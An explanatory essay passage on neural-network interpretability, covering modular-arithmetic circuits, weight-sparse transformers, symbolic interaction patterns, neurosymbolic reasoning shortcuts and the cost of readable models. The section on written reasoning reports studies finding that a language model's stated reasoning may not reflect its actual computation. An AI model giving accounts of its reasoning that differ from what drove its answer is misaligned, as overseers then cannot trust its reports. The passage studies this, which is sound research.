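This translation is short, it describes both the network's computation and its outputs, and a reader who knows some trigonometry can see why it works for all 12,769 sums. It succeeds partly because it uses cosines, since if-then rules about a and b would probably look much like a table of the sums.

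The right notation isn't always obvious. Networks that had learned multiplication modulo a prime looked much messier, as if they needed every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using a mathematical tool suited to addition. Modulo 113, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so their product is 3¹², which is 2. Multiplying the numbers therefore means adding their exponents. Analysing a network in terms of these exponents revealed only a few frequencies and showed that the network multiplied numbers by adding their exponents.

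A network can have a short formula that people miss because they look for it in the wrong terms. Researchers also have to check the formula for each network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which some networks learned a different algorithm for the same sums, and some ran more than one algorithm in parallel. Mathematicians understood modular arithmetic long before anyone trained a network on it. There is no comparable theory of what makes an email sound rude, so researchers studying a network that detects rudeness have much less idea what formula to look for.

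### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to translate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

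They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model had to choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit made a model much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

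In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, a later component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, whose sign determines the closing mark. Written as a program, the circuit is "find the opening mark, copy its type, and close with the same type".

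Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages them over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, the model treats the list as nested and closes it with two. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long nested lists, because two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. When they tested such lists, both the model and ordinary models of similar ability made the mistake. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the explanation predicted an error that nobody had noticed.

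The researchers chose their examples because they looked simple, though, and each circuit took about a day of work. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them. The equivalent components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components that the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. The researchers think the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

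Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested how much of a weight-sparse transformer people could describe without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to describe those places, for example as "the token is a number between 200 and 299".

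To test a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the description applied. If removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.010, and restoring it in the described places cuts that increase to 0.002, then restoring it has recovered 80% of the effect. They also restored the weight everywhere except in the described places, which should recover very little. They required at least 75% recovery on the first test and at most 25% on the second, and repeated both tests on ten new samples of text.

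| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the most influential weights in the sparse models had reliable descriptions. But even in the best model, 85% of the weights that have any effect lacked one. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, and turning the model into a program would require knowing what the weight contributes too.

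Gao and colleagues also tried to study an ordinary model by training it together with a sparse one, using "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's representation of an opening quotation mark from double to single and applied that change to the ordinary model through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with a single mark. They describe this work as preliminary. They also think more capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description.

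### Symbolic patterns in ordinary networks

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) make the much broader claim that many kinds of ordinary networks follow a small number of symbolic patterns without special training.

One method takes a single input, such as a sentence, and picks about ten parts of it. It masks these parts in every possible combination and records the network's output each time. It then describes the outputs as a sum of AND and OR effects. An AND effect is added if all the parts in a group are visible, and an OR effect is added if at least one is. Suppose a network's score for a positive review is 2 when only "good" is visible, 0 when only "not" is visible, −2 when both are, and 0 when neither is. An effect of 2 for "good" and an AND effect of −4 for the pair reproduce all four scores.

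Ten parts can be masked in 1,024 combinations and have 2,048 possible effects, so some set of effects will always match every output. But on average, only 10.2 to 79.1 effects were large enough to matter across image networks, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a network for three-dimensional shapes. The 100 largest effects, together with a constant, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the outputs.

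Zhang and colleagues partly explain this. If a network's average output rises steadily and smoothly as more parts of the input become visible, the network can have only a limited number of large effects. The limit also depends on how far positive and negative effects cancel out, and the researchers measured this cancellation but did not derive it. Some effects recurred across inputs. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, 100 common effects covered 83.0% of the large ones in an average photograph.

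This is good evidence that the outputs contain a lot of regularity, since a random list of 1,024 outputs would not compress so well. It doesn't show whether the network itself uses these patterns. The two exclusive-or networks have the same outputs on the four whole-number inputs, so they get the same description, an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of −1. That description is accurate for both networks, but it doesn't match the mechanism of either, since neither contains a unit that computes OR.

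The patterns also describe how the output changes when researchers mask parts of one particular input. They don't cover parts of a photograph that the researchers never masked, or a sentence with different words. Zhang and colleagues say that their explanation isn't fully equivalent to the function the network computes, and that other representations are possible.

### Networks that pass symbols to a reasoner

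A neurosymbolic model needs less translation because part of it is already symbolic. A neural component converts the input into symbols, and the model then applies explicit rules to them. For example, a network in a car might output "red light" or "pedestrian", and a rule might make the car stop if either is present.

If the car stops, its record can show that the network reported a red light and that the rule applied. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that this explanation is faithful to the symbolic step but doesn't explain how the network produced its symbols. If a symbol is wrong, the explanation is still a clear and valid argument, but it starts from a false premise.

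The symbols may not mean what their names suggest. If the training data show only whether a car should stop, the network can learn to report pedestrians as red lights, because the car should stop for both. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The error would become dangerous if engineers reused the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. In another example, a network sees three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

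Both cases are versions of Drew McDermott's complaint about misleading names in programs, except that here the training procedure attached the wrong meaning to a name that people had chosen in good faith. Marra and colleagues describe several remedies, such as training the network on examples in which people have labelled the symbols themselves. This takes more work, and people must decide in advance which symbols the task needs.

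Sawant and Krejčí describe Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a problem into formal logic and a separate program solves it. The program guarantees that the answer follows from the translation, but someone still has to check that the translation matches the original problem.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the readable text looks like the trace of an expert system such as MYCIN. But MYCIN's trace listed the rules it had run, whereas a language model's written reasoning is itself an output of the network, and no explicit rule ties it to the computation that produced it or to the final answer.

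*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) cites several studies as evidence that these steps do not faithfully reflect a model's internal computation. The text can still affect the answer, because the model reads what it has already written. Suppose a model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant missed two payments. An investigator can change the sentence to say that the applicant missed none, then let the model continue. If it still refuses, the missed payments were probably not the deciding reason. If it now approves the loan, the sentence affected the decision, but the investigator still doesn't know why the model wrote it.

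### The cost in accuracy

People would not need to translate networks if they could use a symbolic model from the start without losing accuracy. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that they often can, and that for high-stakes decisions they should. In her view, there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, especially when the data are a table whose columns have clear meanings. Many different models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. People who can read a model may also find and correct faults in it or in the data, which can make it more accurate. The rule list for predicting reoffending that matched COMPAS's accuracy and the pneumonia model that revealed a problem with asthma both support her argument.

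The rule list may also have tied with more complicated models at predicting reoffending because nothing in a defendant's record predicts it very well, so a complicated model can gain little over a simple one. The tie doesn't show that a rule list could compete with a network at recognising photographs, where a single pixel means almost nothing.

Yang objects that making every part of a large language model readable would reduce what it can represent. Superposition lets the number of concepts a model can store grow exponentially with its dimensions, while allowing only one concept per dimension would limit the model to as many concepts as it has dimensions. This argument assumes that language models rely heavily on superposition, which Cammarata disputes. It also applies only to models that need an enormous number of concepts, so it doesn't conflict with Rudin's claim about tabular data.

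Yang's compromise is to make a model readable only at certain checkpoints. For example, an agent that handles refunds would have to write the amount in a fixed place, where the company could check or change it before the agent continued.

Recent comparisons on tabular data are encouraging but limited. Baugh and colleagues found that their networks did better than standard methods on 7 of 10 datasets before being translated into logic, which made them less accurate. In Baker's *It's 2025* (2025), one language model writes rules in ordinary English and another applies them to each case. A vote among three sets of rules then decides the prediction. Baker disguised the data so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge, for instance by turning Titanic passengers into medical patients. The English rules beat decision trees, rule lists and other readable models on five of six small datasets.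 On the Titanic data, they classified 78.4% of passengers correctly, compared with 76.5% for the best of the other models.

Baker did not include an ordinary neural network, so the results don't measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. The other readable models also did suspiciously badly. Logistic regression got only 68.3% right on a dataset that should have been easy for it, with no noise and a straight boundary between the two classes. The rules are in English, but a language model carries them out, so someone has to check that it follows them.

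The loss of efficiency is much clearer for language models. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary ones of similar ability. If the same ratio held for a model that cost $100 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost at least $10 billion. Gao and colleagues see a lot of room for improvement, but doubt that sparse networks will ever come close to the efficiency of ordinary ones.
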